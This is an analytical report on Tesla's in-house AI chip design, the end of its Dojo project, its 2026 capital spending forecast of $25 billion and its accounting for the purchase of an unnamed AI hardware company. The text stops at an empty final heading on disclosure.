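# Tesla's 2026 AI chip strategy, its $25 billion spending plan and its purchase of an AI hardware company

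## Why a carmaker designs its own AI chips

In April 2026 the electric-car maker Tesla raised its forecast of capital spending for the year (cash for factories, machines and computing clusters) from about $20 billion to more than $25 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Boosts Spending Plan to $25 Billion for AI, Robot Push* (2026). In the last note of its quarterly filing that week, Tesla also disclosed that it had agreed to pay as much as $2 billion, in shares and other equity awards, for an AI hardware company that it did not name, as Electrek reported in *Tesla (TSLA) quietly discloses $2 billion AI hardware company acquisition* (2026). Electrek's *Tesla quietly closes its secret ~$2 billion AI hardware deal* (2026) reported that the purchase closed in the second quarter at $1.95 billion, of which $1.73 billion depends on employees staying or on the technology being deployed, and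 that Tesla had still not named the company. In October, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B* that Tesla had lowered its spending forecast to more than $20 billion.

Tesla's $25 billion spending plan and its purchase of an AI hardware company both follow from its decision ten years earlier to design its own processors instead of buying them. Up to the end of 2025, that decision had worked fairly well for the chips in its cars and badly for those in its data centres.

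### Training, inference and foundries

Tesla's driver-assistance software, sold as Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on neural networks that take in camera video and help work out how the car should move. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training finds good values for these weights. A cluster of thousands of chips runs the network over recorded driving, measures how wrong the outputs are, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. This can take weeks, and an hour's delay in processing any one video clip doesn't matter.

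Inference means running a trained network. The weights stay fixed, and the chip computes an output from the latest camera images. In a car, this has to happen many times a second on one small computer that runs off the same battery as the motor.

So the two jobs pull a chip designer in different directions. A training chip needs fairly precise arithmetic, a lot of memory and very fast links to its neighbours, because the chips in a cluster have to keep exchanging results. An inference chip for a car can get by with coarse arithmetic and no neighbours at all, but it has to answer quickly and stay cool. (The line isn't absolute. A chip built for one job can usually do the other, only less efficiently, and Musk's decision about Tesla's training chip in 2025 turned on how much less.)

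Designing chips is a separate business from manufacturing them. Designers use software to produce a set of files. Manufacturing requires a factory, or "fab", that costs billions of dollars. Most chip designers therefore hire a foundry, a company such as TSMC or Samsung that manufactures other firms' designs. Foundries sell generations of manufacturing technology called process nodes, with names like "14 nm" or "3 nm". Nodes with smaller numbers have smaller transistors, fit more of them on a chip and use less energy per operation, but cost more.

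When Tesla presented its first chip in April 2019, a financial analyst asked whether the company was also manufacturing it. Samsung was making it in Austin, Texas, on a 14 nm process. In *Tesla Drives into Chip Design*, McLellan (2019) found the question a bit bewildered, and his figures show how little of a factory Tesla needed. He estimated that the Austin factory produced around 50,000 wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) a month, and that Tesla built around 2,000 cars a week. Each car takes two chips and a wafer holds roughly 230, so Tesla needed about 20 wafers a week. The car figure looks low, but even if it were tripled, Tesla would have used well under 1% of the factory's capacity.

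### From design to volume production

A chip design starts with an architecture, which sets out what the chip must do and which blocks will do it. Engineers then write the logic, simulate it, and lay out the transistors and wires. Tape-out is when they send the finished design to the foundry, before any chip exists. Much work remains after that, as the dates for Tesla's first car chip in WikiChip's *FSD Chip* show.

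| Stage | What happens | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Architecture, logic, simulation, layout | February 2016 to August 2017 | 18 |
| First silicon | The foundry makes the first test chips | August to December 2017 | 4 |
| Correction | Engineers test the chips, change the design and tape out again (a "respin") | December 2017 to April 2018 | 4 |
| Qualification | The foundry makes the revised chip, and engineers check that it is fit for cars | April to July 2018 | 3 |
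| Ramp | Volume production, trials in employees' cars, first customer cars | July 2018 to March 2019 | 8 |

That makes 37 months, and 19 of them came after the first tape-out, even though the first test chips worked.

Tesla's chip was also relatively easy to design. It went from architecture to tape-out in only 14 months, according to Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues, the engineers who presented it at the Hot Chips conference in 2019. They used proven blocks for standard functions, such as the general-purpose cores and the memory controller, and designed only the neural-network part from scratch. The 14 nm manufacturing process was already mature. One chip can't establish an industry norm, but Tesla's later AI5 is on a similar schedule. Tom's Hardware estimated that a sample Musk showed in spring 2026 could reach products in 2027 if it needed no respin.

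### The car computer

Tesla's first driver-assistance computer, in 2014, used a processor from the Israeli company Mobileye. The two companies parted in 2016, and Tesla switched to a computer from Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI processors. By then, Tesla had already begun work on a replacement, with a design team formed in February 2016 under the chip architects Jim Keller and Pete Bannon. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019), Bannon asked Musk whether he was really willing to pay for a custom system. Musk replied, "Will we win?" When Bannon said yes, Musk agreed to pay for it.

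A carmaker that designs its own chip is partly trying to save electricity. At the 2019 presentation, Musk said that the computer's power draw has a "massive impact on city range", according to CleanTechnica's notes (2019). The effect is larger in cities because a slow car runs its computer for longer over each mile. For illustration, a 500-watt computer would use about 8 watt-hours per mile at 65 miles an hour and 33 at 15 miles an hour, while the car needs very roughly 250 watt-hours per mile to move itself. City range matters for robotaxis because Musk expected most of their business to be in cities.

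Bannon and colleagues therefore set a ceiling of 100 watts for the whole computer, which also had to fit the old one's slot behind the glovebox so that Tesla could retrofit existing cars. The new computer drew 72 watts, about 25% more than the 57 watts of the Nvidia-based system before it. But according to WikiChip, Tesla measured it processing 21 times as many camera frames per second on the same software, or about 17 times as many frames for each unit of energy.

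Cost mattered mainly because Tesla wanted two complete chips in every car for safety. Each would have its own memory and power supply and plan the car's next move independently, so that the car could keep driving if one failed. Cheaper parts made the second chip affordable. Bannon and colleagues reported that the new computer cost 0.8 times as much, apparently compared with the one it replaced. That figure seems to cover parts but not the engineers' salaries, an expense that only a company selling hundreds of thousands of cars can keep small per car.

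Probably the best argument for a custom chip is that Tesla can fit it to its own neural networks. In the example network that Bannon and colleagues analysed, 99.7% of all operations were multiply-accumulates, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. They therefore filled most of each neural-network block with a 96-by-96 grid of multiply-accumulate units. Each chip has two of these grids, running at two billion cycles a second. Each unit does two operations per cycle, so one grid performs 96 × 96 × 2 × 2 billion, or about 37 trillion, operations a second, and a chip performs about 74 trillion. The units multiply 8-bit whole numbers and add in 32-bit whole numbers, because a 32-bit floating-point addition takes roughly nine times the energy of a whole-number one. Each grid also has 32 megabytes of on-chip memory beside it, which avoids most accesses to external memory,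 which is slower and uses more energy.

The designers also tuned the chip for a "batch size of one". A data-centre processor gathers many inputs and handles them together, which is efficient but delays the first input. A car has to react quickly, so Tesla's chip starts processing each image as it arrives.

A supplier like Nvidia can't strip a chip down this far because it has to serve many customers with different networks. But Tesla fixed its design in 2017 around the kind of network it was then running, and a network with a different mix of operations would use the chip less efficiently.

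Tesla also oversold its computer by comparing its 144 trillion operations a second with 30 trillion for an Nvidia chip, Xavier. Nvidia objected at once, and MIT Technology Review noted that Tesla's board had less than half the processing power of Nvidia's equivalent computer. McLellan added that half of the 144 trillion belonged to the backup chip. Nvidia had the stronger argument on raw speed, but Tesla's case for its own design required only enough speed within 100 watts, at a price that allowed two of everything.

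Work on a second design had begun by about the spring of 2018. Musk said at the 2019 event that "in 2 years, ours will be 3 times better". The successor computer, Hardware 4, reached customers only in early 2023, again with a chip from Samsung. Tesla later renamed it AI4, and it remains the current generation. (In November 2026 Tesla relabelled AI4 and the coming AI5 and AI6 as SI4, SI5 and SI6. Everything written before then uses the AI names.)

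### Dojo, 2019 to 2025

The car chip runs neural networks but doesn't train them. Tesla bought thousands of Nvidia processors for training, and Dojo was its attempt to stop depending on them. Musk mentioned Dojo at the April 2019 event, and Ganesh Venkataramanan, who led the project, showed the hardware in August 2021.

The chip, called the D1, had 354 small processor cores and was about two and a half times the size of the car chip. TSMC made it on a 7 nm process. More unusually, Tesla mounted 25 D1 chips edge to edge, five by five, on a single wafer-sized carrier called a "training tile", with power coming in through one face. In an ordinary cluster, chips sit on separate boards and exchange data over cables and switches, and during training they spend a good deal of time waiting for data from one another. On a tile, data had to travel only millimetres to reach the next chip. One tile could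 do about 9,000 trillion operations a second, and tiles could connect to form larger machines.

Dojo went into production in July 2023. That year Morgan Stanley estimated that it could eventually add $500 billion to Tesla's market value. Musk was more cautious, telling investors in January 2024, "I would think of Dojo as a long shot", but one worth taking because the reward could be very high. Meanwhile, Tesla kept buying Nvidia processors. In the last quarter of 2024 it finished Cortex, a cluster of 50,000 Nvidia H100s at its Texas factory. Data Center Dynamics noted that Tesla did not mention Dojo in the shareholder presentation announcing the cluster.

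Tesla ended the Dojo project in August 2025. Bloomberg News' *Tesla Disbands Dojo Team in Blow to AI Autonomous Effort* cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that Musk had ordered the shutdown and that Bannon, who by then led the project, was leaving. Tesla would move the remaining staff to other computing projects and rely more on Nvidia and AMD for computing power. Musk then confirmed the change on X. He wrote that it made no sense for Tesla to divide its resources between two quite different chip designs when the AI5, the AI6 and their successors would be "excellent for inference and at least pretty good for training". Under this plan, Tesla would build a supercomputer by connecting many of its car chips.

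Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2025) for that quarter includes a $238 million charge for supercomputer assets, contract cancellations and employee dismissals. The company attributed the charge to "convergence of AI chip design efforts".

How far should one believe Musk's reason? There is something in it. Each design needs its own architecture, tape-out, corrections and software, and the same few people were behind both of Tesla's. Venkataramanan, Bannon and Benjamin Floering, for instance, all appear among the authors of Talpes, Gorti and colleagues (2020), in *Compute Solution for Tesla's Full Self-Driving Computer*. Nor did Musk invent the idea of merging the chips for the occasion, since he had floated it on an earnings call on July 23, two weeks before the news broke. On the other hand, Bloomberg News also reported that the Dojo team had recently lost about 20 people to a single startup. It is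 easier to see the wisdom of having one chip team when the second has just walked out. The two explanations are compatible, and nothing public settles how much weight each deserves. (The decision did not last, either: Tesla restarted Dojo in January 2026.)

### DensityAI

Venkataramanan, Floering and Bill Chang, all formerly of Tesla, founded the startup, DensityAI, to build chips, hardware and software for AI data centres serving robotics, AI agents and the car industry. Tesla had intended Dojo to do a similar job, but DensityAI would serve outside customers. Some observers later suspected that DensityAI was the company Tesla bought in 2026, but Tesla has not confirmed this.

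Even its founding date is slightly uncertain. In August 2025, TechSpot dated it to 2024, while Bloomberg News called the company "newly formed". The Information's later article, *Startup Founded by ex-Tesla Dojo Leaders Nears $10 Billion Valuation*, describes the company as "founded just a year ago". The company made no public announcements in its first months, which may fully explain the discrepancy.

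### What Tesla trains on now

Evidence up to August 2026 suggests that Tesla still trains mainly on Nvidia processors. For the first quarter of 2026, Converge Digest listed the original Cortex cluster at more than 100,000 "H100 equivalents" and Cortex 2 at more than 130,000. An H100 equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 processor, so the chips counted need not be Nvidia's. But Cortex began as an all-Nvidia cluster, and Tesla's next training chip, Dojo 3, was still in development. In August 2026, Electrek's *Tesla loses another top chip engineer to ex-Dojo startup DensityAI* described the company as having shifted to Nvidia for training.

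## The spending plan, January to April 2026

In 2026 Tesla planned to buy many more processors for its training clusters while also paying for half a dozen factories. On January 28, finance chief Vaibhav Taneja told investors to expect capital expenditure "in excess of $20 billion" for the year, according to the call transcript in MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026). Tesla had spent $8.9 billion in 2023, $11.3 billion in 2024 and $8.5 billion in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Tesla raises 2026 capex to $25 billion* (2026). The January forecast slightly exceeded the previous two years combined. It was also almost twice what Wall Street had expected, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Plots $20 Billion Splurge to Support Musk’s AI Future* (2026).

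Twelve weeks later, on April 22, Taneja raised the forecast to more than $25 billion on an earnings call (Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*).

Tesla gave both numbers as minimums but did not commit to either. In its annual report, Tesla (2025) said it might slow its capital spending if its factories started up more slowly than expected. It had also spent slightly less in 2025 than the $9 billion it had forecast.

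### What Tesla planned to buy

Tesla's official description of the plan is a single sentence in its first-quarter 10-Q, the quarterly report that US companies file with the securities regulator. Tesla forecast capital expenditures "in excess of $25 billion in 2026, driven by our AI initiatives". It said these initiatives include computing infrastructure and data centres, production lines and facilities for manufacturing and research, a growing fleet of AI-enabled machines that Tesla operates itself, and "our retail, service and charging footprint".

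Taneja was more specific on the January call, naming six factories. The table combines his list with the status Tesla reported in April, mostly in its shareholder presentation, *Q1 2026 Update* (2026).

| Factory | Product | Status in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium refinery, Texas | Refined lithium for batteries | Early ramp |
| LFP factory, Nevada | Lithium iron phosphate battery cells | Early ramp |
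| Cybercab line, Texas | Two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals | Pilot production |
| Semi factory, Nevada | Electric heavy truck | Pilot production |
| Megafactory near Houston, Texas | Megapack 3, a battery for electricity grids | Construction |
| Optimus factory, Fremont, California | Humanoid robot | Construction |

Tesla stopped making the Model S and Model X, its two oldest cars, to make room for the Optimus factory. It designed this first line to build a million robots a year. It was also preparing a site in Texas for a second line, with a long-term target of ten million a year, and Musk expected production there to start around the summer of 2027.

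Taneja said the money would also go to extra capacity at existing factories, AI computing, and bigger fleets of robotaxis and Optimus robots. The fleets count as capital expenditure because Tesla keeps these machines as long-lived assets, like machine tools. When it builds a car for a customer, the cost goes into inventory and then into the cost of sales.

Most of the computing money goes to Cortex, the training clusters at the Texas factory. The capacities listed for Cortex 1 and Cortex 2 total 230,000 H100 equivalents, but an unknown part of Cortex 2's 130,000 was not yet online in April. Tesla described Cortex 2 as in "early ramp" and noted that early-ramp figures include expected capacity. The Next Web reported a plan to more than double computing capacity in about six months, which is roughly what bringing all of Cortex 2 online would do.

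A good part of the $5 billion increase probably came from projects that Tesla had left out of its January forecast. This can't be confirmed from the filings, because Tesla used the same list of purposes, word for word, in the annual report and the April 10-Q, and changed only the number. Both forecasts included the six factories. But on the January call, Taneja said that the $20 billion left out any investment in solar cell manufacturing or in the Terafab, the very large chip factory that Musk wanted to build. On the April call, he said that Tesla had begun ordering equipment for solar manufacturing and for a smaller research chip factory in Austin, and was also putting more into AI infrastructure.

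Tesla published no breakdown with either forecast. The annual report and the 10-Q each contain only a total, and the outlook page of the shareholder presentation has no capital spending figure. Musk called the research fab "a $3 billion dollar-ish initiative", but he meant the whole project and didn't say how much of the money would be spent in 2026. The Next Web described the six production lines as the largest category of spending. That is plausible, but Musk and Taneja did not rank the categories in their opening remarks on either call.

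### What the $25 billion covers and what it leaves out

Many headlines presented the $25 billion as an AI budget. Tesla encouraged this by placing all the spending under "AI initiatives", which, read literally, includes car showrooms and charging stations. Of the six factories, three make batteries or battery materials and one makes trucks. Only the other two, for the Cybercab and Optimus, make products that would be useless without Tesla's neural networks. In January, Musk justified the solar equipment partly as a source of power for AI data centres, but a definition of AI spending that broad would cover almost anything a company builds.

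A narrower definition would cover the Cortex clusters, the research fab, the robot and Cybercab production lines, and the robotaxi fleet. These could well account for more than half of the total, but it is impossible to tell without a breakdown.

The cost of designing the AI5 and the chips after it falls under operating expenses, not the $25 billion of capital expenditure. Accountants treat a purchase as capital expenditure if it creates an asset that lasts for years, such as a building or a rack of processors. The company then spreads the cost over the asset's life as depreciation. Salaries, which make up most of the cost of chip design, are an expense in the quarter when the company pays them. In its annual report, Tesla defined research and development expense as mainly the cost of engineering and research staff, together with facilities, prototypes and outside services. On the April call,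 Taneja mentioned the development of the AI5 under operating expenses, before he discussed capital expenditure.

Research and development cost Tesla $1.95 billion in the first quarter, 38% more than a year earlier. This covers cars, batteries, software and robots as well as chips, and Tesla doesn't say how much the chip team costs. (Some spending on chip development, for instance on laboratory equipment, would count as capital expenditure. But the bulk shouldn't.)

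Tesla's research expense includes depreciation on its data centres. Tesla therefore records the cost of the processors in Cortex first as capital expenditure, when it pays for them, and again as research expense, gradually over later years. Adding the two totals to estimate Tesla's "AI spending" over several years would count some of the same money twice.

Neither total includes chips for customers' cars. Tesla buys them from Samsung as parts, like tyres, and counts them in the cost of the cars it sells.

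Two other transactions, each worth about $2 billion, also fall outside the $25 billion. One is the purchase of the AI hardware company, because Tesla agreed to pay for it in stock and equity awards instead of cash. The other is a stake in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. In January Tesla agreed to buy preferred shares in xAI, Musk's AI company, and by March this investment had become SpaceX common stock, amounting to less than 1% of the company. Tesla paid $2.00 billion in cash for this investment, but because it bought shares in another business, the cash-flow statement lists the payment separately, just below capital expenditure.

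Tesla's free cash flow, which it defines as cash from operations minus capital expenditure, also excludes the SpaceX stake. It was $1.44 billion in the first quarter. Capital expenditure and the SpaceX purchase together exceeded cash from operations by about $0.56 billion. Tesla's cash and short-term investments still grew by almost $0.7 billion, to $44.7 billion, largely because it borrowed about $0.8 billion more than it repaid and raised $0.36 billion from stock options and other share issues.

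### Three quarters at $7.5 billion

Tesla made $2.49 billion of capital expenditures in the first quarter. To reach $25 billion, it had to spend another $22.5 billion in nine months, or $7.5 billion a quarter. Tully (2026), in *Tesla stock dives on news that it earned next to nothing*, pointed out that this was three times the first-quarter rate and nearly double the roughly $4 billion a quarter that Tesla's operations had been bringing in.

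The table compares this with the five quarters up to April, in billions of dollars. The last row is an illustration that assumes Tesla spends exactly $25 billion and its operations keep generating cash at the average rate of the previous four quarters.

| Quarter | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 2.16 | 1.49 | 0.66 |
| Q2 2025 | 2.54 | 2.39 | 0.15 |
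| Q3 2025 | 6.24 | 2.25 | 3.99 |
| Q4 2025 | 3.81 | 2.39 | 1.42 |
| Q1 2026 | 3.94 | 2.49 | 1.44 |
| Each remaining quarter of 2026, if Tesla met the plan | 4.13 | 7.50 | −3.37 |

Tesla would therefore have used about $10 billion of its savings by the end of the year. This estimate is slightly optimistic because the average includes the third quarter of 2025, when American buyers rushed to order before a tax credit expired. Without that quarter, the estimate rises to about $12 billion.

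Taneja told investors that free cash flow would be negative for the rest of 2026, and that the heavy investment was just starting and would last "a couple of years". Tesla also warned in the 10-Q that periods of high capital spending "will necessitate additional funding beyond our operating cash flow".

Tesla could fairly easily afford its spending plan for 2026. It had $44.7 billion in cash and short-term investments against $9.0 billion of debt, plus $5.0 billion of undrawn credit. Tully asked whether Tesla would have to borrow or issue new shares, and for the first year it didn't need to do either. Funding the spending would be harder over a longer period. At a shortfall of $3.4 billion a quarter, the cash and investments would last a little over three years, and no carmaker would want to run them down to zero. They would run out considerably sooner if Tesla ended up paying for a large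 share of the Terafab.

Another worry was whether Tesla could spend the money this fast. First-quarter capital expenditure was about 40% below what analysts had expected, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026). Analysts had also expected Tesla to burn $1.43 billion of cash in the quarter, but it generated $1.44 billion. Capital expenditure was $2.49 billion, so analysts must have expected roughly $4.2 billion. Spending that hadn't happened yet therefore explains about $1.7 billion, or more than half, of the $2.9 billion difference in cash flow.

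Payment timing may explain part of the delay. The forecast counts spending when Tesla pays, and at the end of March the company still owed $2.8 billion for property and equipment it had already acquired, up from $1.6 billion a year earlier. But even if Tesla had paid all of those bills immediately, it would still have needed to spend well over $6 billion in each remaining quarter.

### Musk's case and the investors' doubts

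Musk opened the April call by discussing the spending, which he called "well-justified for a substantially increased future revenue stream". He predicted that it would "pay off in a very big way". He expected most of this revenue to come from products that Tesla had barely begun to make, and thought Optimus would probably be the biggest product ever made by any company.

He also argued that Tesla was not alone, since most or all of the major technology firms were sharply raising their own investment. The Next Web reported that he compared Tesla with Amazon, which planned to spend $200 billion in 2026, and Google, which planned to spend $175–185 billion. In Alvarez's transcript, however, he refers in his opening remarks only to "major technology companies" and gives no names or amounts.

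The comparison supports Musk's case less than he suggested. Tesla's $25 billion is modest for a company with its ambitions, at about an eighth of Amazon's figure, but Amazon and Google rent out much of their computing capacity through existing cloud businesses. Tesla's revenue in 2025 was about $95 billion, nearly all of it from cars, batteries and related services. The plan was equivalent to 26% of that, up from 9% the year before. On the same call, Musk said that he didn't expect robotaxi revenue to be "super material" in 2026, and that Optimus production would be "quite slow at first". Tesla would therefore spend most of the $25 billion before anyone could tell whether he was right.

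Investors seem to have liked Tesla's results but not its spending plan. The shares rose as much as 4% in after-hours trading when Tesla published its cash flow, then fell to 2.4% below the closing price after Musk and Taneja spoke, according to The Standard. Bloomberg reported them down 3.2% the next morning. Around midday, IndustryWeek's *Tesla Capex Plans Balloon by Another $5 Billion* (2026) put the price at about $378, while Tully put it at $373, a fall of 3.7%.

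We can't tell from the share price how much of the reversal was due to capital spending. The timing is consistent with a link, and Mirajkar (2026), in *Tesla postQ snapshot*, blamed the reversal on the size of the spending and the risk that Tesla would fail to carry out its AI and self-driving plans. But the fall was oddly large for a reaction to one year's spending. With Tesla worth about $1.45 trillion, a 2.4% fall removes about $35 billion of market value, which is more than the whole year's plan and seven times the increase that Taneja had just announced. Perhaps investors took the forecast as a sign of several expensive years to come. They may also have been reacting to Musk, who had just admitted that cars with Hardware 3, the computer that Tesla introduced in 2019, would never drive themselves unsupervised without new computers and cameras.

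Tesla's existing business gave skeptics more reason for concern. It delivered about 358,000 vehicles in the quarter, fewer than the 370,000 analysts had expected. Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities, usually a Tesla enthusiast, called this an "underwhelming start" to the year, according to Axios' *Tesla's earnings rise, but AI expenses are adding up* (2026). Operating expenses rose 37% from a year earlier, and the operating margin fell for the second quarter in a row, to 4.2%.

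Tully went furthest, calculating that Tesla's core business had earned only $21 million in the quarter. He started with a profit of $491 million, then subtracted $297 million from regulatory credits (which Tesla sells to other carmakers) and $173 million that he counted as gains on Bitcoin. But Tesla recorded a loss of $222 million on its digital assets, or $173 million after tax at the rate Tully seems to have used. He apparently subtracted this loss when, under his own method, he should have added it back, which gives about $367 million.

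His pessimism has better support elsewhere. Taneja disclosed one-time benefits of about $230 million from warranty costs and more than $250 million from tariffs, and without those, most or all of the $367 million disappears. (Adding back the quarter's currency losses would restore some of it. Core profit depends a good deal on who is choosing the core.)

Profit is a poor measure of whether Tesla could pay for the plan. Depreciation and stock awards reduced its first-quarter profit by about $2.6 billion without using any cash, which is the main reason Tesla earned $0.5 billion but brought in $3.9 billion in cash. Depreciation will reduce profit more as the plan goes on, because every factory and computing cluster Tesla buys adds to it for years, whether or not the robots sell.

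## The purchase of the AI hardware company, April to July 2026

Tesla disclosed the purchase in a single sentence, Note 14, at the end of the accounts in its first-quarter 10-Q. It had agreed in April to buy "an AI hardware company" for up to $2.00 billion in common stock and equity awards. About $1.8 billion of this was subject to "certain service conditions and/or performance milestones", which depended on "the successful deployment of the company's technology".

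The note is headed "Subsequent Events", where companies usually report events that happen after a quarter ends but before they file the report. Tesla did not describe the technology or say how many shares it would issue. Electrek reported the disclosure the day after the April earnings call and noted that Tesla had not mentioned the deal on the call or in its shareholder letter. Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Gizmodo's *Tesla Reveals Mysterious $2 Billion AI Hardware Deal in SEC Filing* (2026).

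Tesla gave the final terms in its second-quarter 10-Q, which Electrek quoted in July.

| | April agreement | At closing |
|---|---|---|
| Total price | Up to $2.00 billion | $1.95 billion |
| Contingent equity | About $1.8 billion | $1.73 billion |
| Unconditional part | About $0.2 billion | About $0.22 billion |

Contingent equity, which is stock or awards that people earn only if they stay for a set time or meet set milestones, made up 89% of the final price. Tesla recorded the remaining $222 million as "a patent and related developed technology intangible asset". Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), its shareholder presentation, does not mention the purchase in its highlights or in its passage on AI chips.

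Electrek called the deal an acqui-hire, meaning a purchase made mainly to hire a team. That's plausible, especially since Tesla had lost about 20 Dojo engineers to a single startup the year before. But Tesla tied some of the stock to getting the technology into use, not just to the team staying, so it presumably wanted the technology too and wasn't sure it would work. If the team left or the technology failed, Tesla could end up paying little more than a tenth of the headline price.

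Tesla joins the conditions with "and/or", so some of the $1.73 billion may require only that employees stay, while the rest also requires a successful deployment. Tesla doesn't say how much falls into each group.

### How Tesla accounted for the deal

Tesla classified the purchase as an asset acquisition. US accounting rules treat this differently from a business combination, in which the buyer takes over a working business. Under these rules, a business has inputs, such as technology, and a process that can turn them into products or other output. A team of engineers can count as such a process.

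However, the rules apply a simpler test first. If substantially all the value of the acquired assets lies in one asset or a group of similar assets, the purchase does not count as buying a business, regardless of how many engineers join the buyer. Tesla recorded one asset, the patent with its related technology, so it probably relied on this simpler test.

The classification has several consequences:

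| | Business combination | Asset acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the acquired assets in the buyer's accounts | Their estimated fair value | What the buyer paid for them |
| Any price above that value | Goodwill, a separate asset | No goodwill |
| Lawyers' fees and other deal costs | An immediate expense | Part of the asset's cost |
| Name of the acquired company | Required if the deal is material | No equivalent requirement |

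Suppose an engineer sells her startup for $100 million in stock but must give back $90 million of it if she resigns within four years. Accountants treat $10 million as the price of the startup and $90 million as pay for the next four years of work, because someone who was only selling a company would keep the whole sum whether or not she worked for the buyer.

This explains why Tesla recorded the asset at almost exactly the value of the unconditional part of the deal. Even if Tesla had privately thought the patent was worth $2 billion, it would have recorded about the same figure, because the contingent equity goes into the accounts as employee pay. Electrek wrote that Tesla had assigned "just $222 million of hard value" to what it bought, as if this were Tesla's appraisal of the technology, but the figure is closer to a record of what Tesla paid unconditionally.

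When that pay becomes an expense depends on its conditions. If employees only have to stay, the company spreads the value of the stock over the period they must work for it, starting immediately. If they also have to meet a milestone, the company records no expense until it considers the milestone "probable". It then records the expense for the work they have already done all at once, and spreads the rest over the remaining time.

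The table shows the expense, in millions of dollars, for a hypothetical $1 billion award that employees can earn over four years.

| Condition | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees only have to stay | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| They must also meet a milestone, which becomes probable at the start of year 3 | 0 | 0 | 750 | 250 |
| The milestone never becomes probable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

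If Tesla comes to expect a successful deployment, it will record a large expense, which will reduce its reported profit at first.

### What Tesla meant by "improbable"

Tesla booked no expense for the performance-based awards in the second quarter because, in its words, "the performance conditions were determined to be improbable". Electrek called this the most striking detail of the filing. It read "improbable" as Tesla's own assessment of the technology it had just bought, and concluded that Tesla was "all but conceding it may not pan out".

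In accounting, "probable" means that an event is likely to occur. The rules give no percentage, but accountants commonly look for a chance of roughly 70–80%. A milestone with a 60% chance could therefore fail the test, even though it isn't improbable in the ordinary sense. Tesla would then book zero for it, as it would for a milestone with a 5% chance.

Tesla's other stock awards show that it can label a milestone "not probable" without expecting to miss it. In 2025 Tesla granted Musk about 424 million shares in 12 instalments, which he can earn by meeting operational and stock-market targets within ten years. In its first-quarter 10-Q, Tesla considered only one of the operational milestones probable, the delivery of 20 million vehicles in total. It classed the other 11, which carry $106–120 billion in potential expense, as "not probable". They include delivering a million robots, even though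 Tesla was spending billions of dollars on the robots and preparing a factory to build a million a year.

Musk's targets are extreme, so awards to other employees make a fairer comparison. At the end of March, Tesla had $1.84 billion of performance-based awards to employees that it had not yet booked as an expense. It considered $721 million of this probable, which leaves about $1.1 billion, or 61%, that it did not. So most of Tesla's ordinary performance awards were in the same position as the ones it gave for the AI hardware company. (That $1.84 billion also shows how large the deal was by the standards of employee pay. Its contingent equity was nearly as big as all of those awards combined.)

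Tesla's judgement that the milestones were improbable suggests that the technology was not nearly ready to deploy. Tesla made that judgement within about three months of the agreement, which is also consistent with a product that still needed a lot of development. But Tesla has not disclosed the milestones, so outsiders can't tell whether they require a working prototype or a million chips in cars.

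Tesla itself judges whether the milestones are probable, and its answer affects its profit. If it had considered every milestone probable and spread the $1.73 billion over four years, the expense would have been about $108 million a quarter, compared with operating income of $398 million in the second quarter. Auditors can challenge a company's estimate, but Tesla describes its assessment of Musk's milestones as "subjective", and it had no financial reason to record the expense sooner.

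Electrek also slightly overstated the result when it wrote that Tesla had "recorded nothing", because Tesla's statement covers only the performance-based awards. If some of the contingent equity required only that employees stay, Tesla should already have been recording an expense for that part.

### How much the purchase dilutes shareholders

A company that pays in new shares spends no cash, but each existing share then represents a smaller part of the company. To estimate the effect here, we can divide the price by the value of a share. Tesla's stock traded at about $376 on April 27, according to Electrek's *Tesla files to deliver Elon Musk’s $56 billion pay package* (2026):

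$1.95 billion ÷ $376 ≈ 5.2 million shares

Tesla had 3,756 million shares outstanding in mid-April, so the whole purchase would increase the share count by about 0.14%. A 1% stake in Tesla would shrink to about 0.9986%. At the June 16 price of $404.66, which Electrek also reported, the increase would be smaller, at 4.8 million shares, or 0.13%.

Both estimates assume that everyone receives ordinary shares. If some of the awards are stock options, the number of shares could be higher, because an option is usually worth less than a share. The 3,756 million also includes about 520 million restricted shares from two of Musk's pay awards. Excluding them raises the dilution to only about 0.16%. Tesla issued about 4 million shares for ordinary employee awards in the first quarter.

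The unconditional $222 million comes to about 0.6 million shares, or 0.016% of the company. Electrek's two main objections therefore weaken each other. If the milestones are unlikely to be met, shareholders will probably avoid much of the dilution. They face the full dilution only if the team stays and Tesla uses the technology, which is presumably what they want.

Electrek called the purchase part of a "stock-fueled buying spree", noting that Tesla's share count rose by about 198 million in the first half of 2026. It complained that shareholders were "diluting themselves by hundreds of millions of shares" to fund deals they couldn't evaluate. Tesla had said it issued the new shares for "equity incentive awards and acquisitions", which makes it sound as if acquisitions played a large part.

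Nearly all of the increase came from Musk's pay. In 2018 Tesla granted him options on what are now 303,960,630 shares (Tesla, *Registration Statement on Form S-8*, 2026). A Delaware court cancelled the award, but the state's supreme court restored it in December 2025, and Musk exercised the options in June. Tesla kept 17.5 million shares to cover the exercise price. That left the 286.4 million that Musk (2026) reported in *Schedule 13G*, a form that large shareholders use to disclose their holdings. In April he had forfeited 96 million other shares, because Tesla had granted them as a substitute in case he never got the 2018 award back.

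| Change in Tesla's share count, first half of 2026 | Millions of shares |
|---|---|
| Shares from Musk's 2018 options | +286.4 |
| Musk's forfeited substitute award | −96.0 |
| Employee awards in the first quarter | About +4 |
| Everything else, including the purchase | About +4 |
| Total | About +198 |

The "everything else" row is Electrek's total minus the other rows, so it's only approximate. It also has to include the second quarter's employee awards. This suggests that Tesla had not yet issued most of the contingent stock by the end of June.

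Even Musk's shares hardly surprised investors. Tesla's diluted share count, used to calculate earnings per share, allows for options that holders could profitably exercise. Tesla reported that this count rose only from 3,538 million in the first quarter to 3,540 million in the second.

### Whether Tesla should have disclosed more

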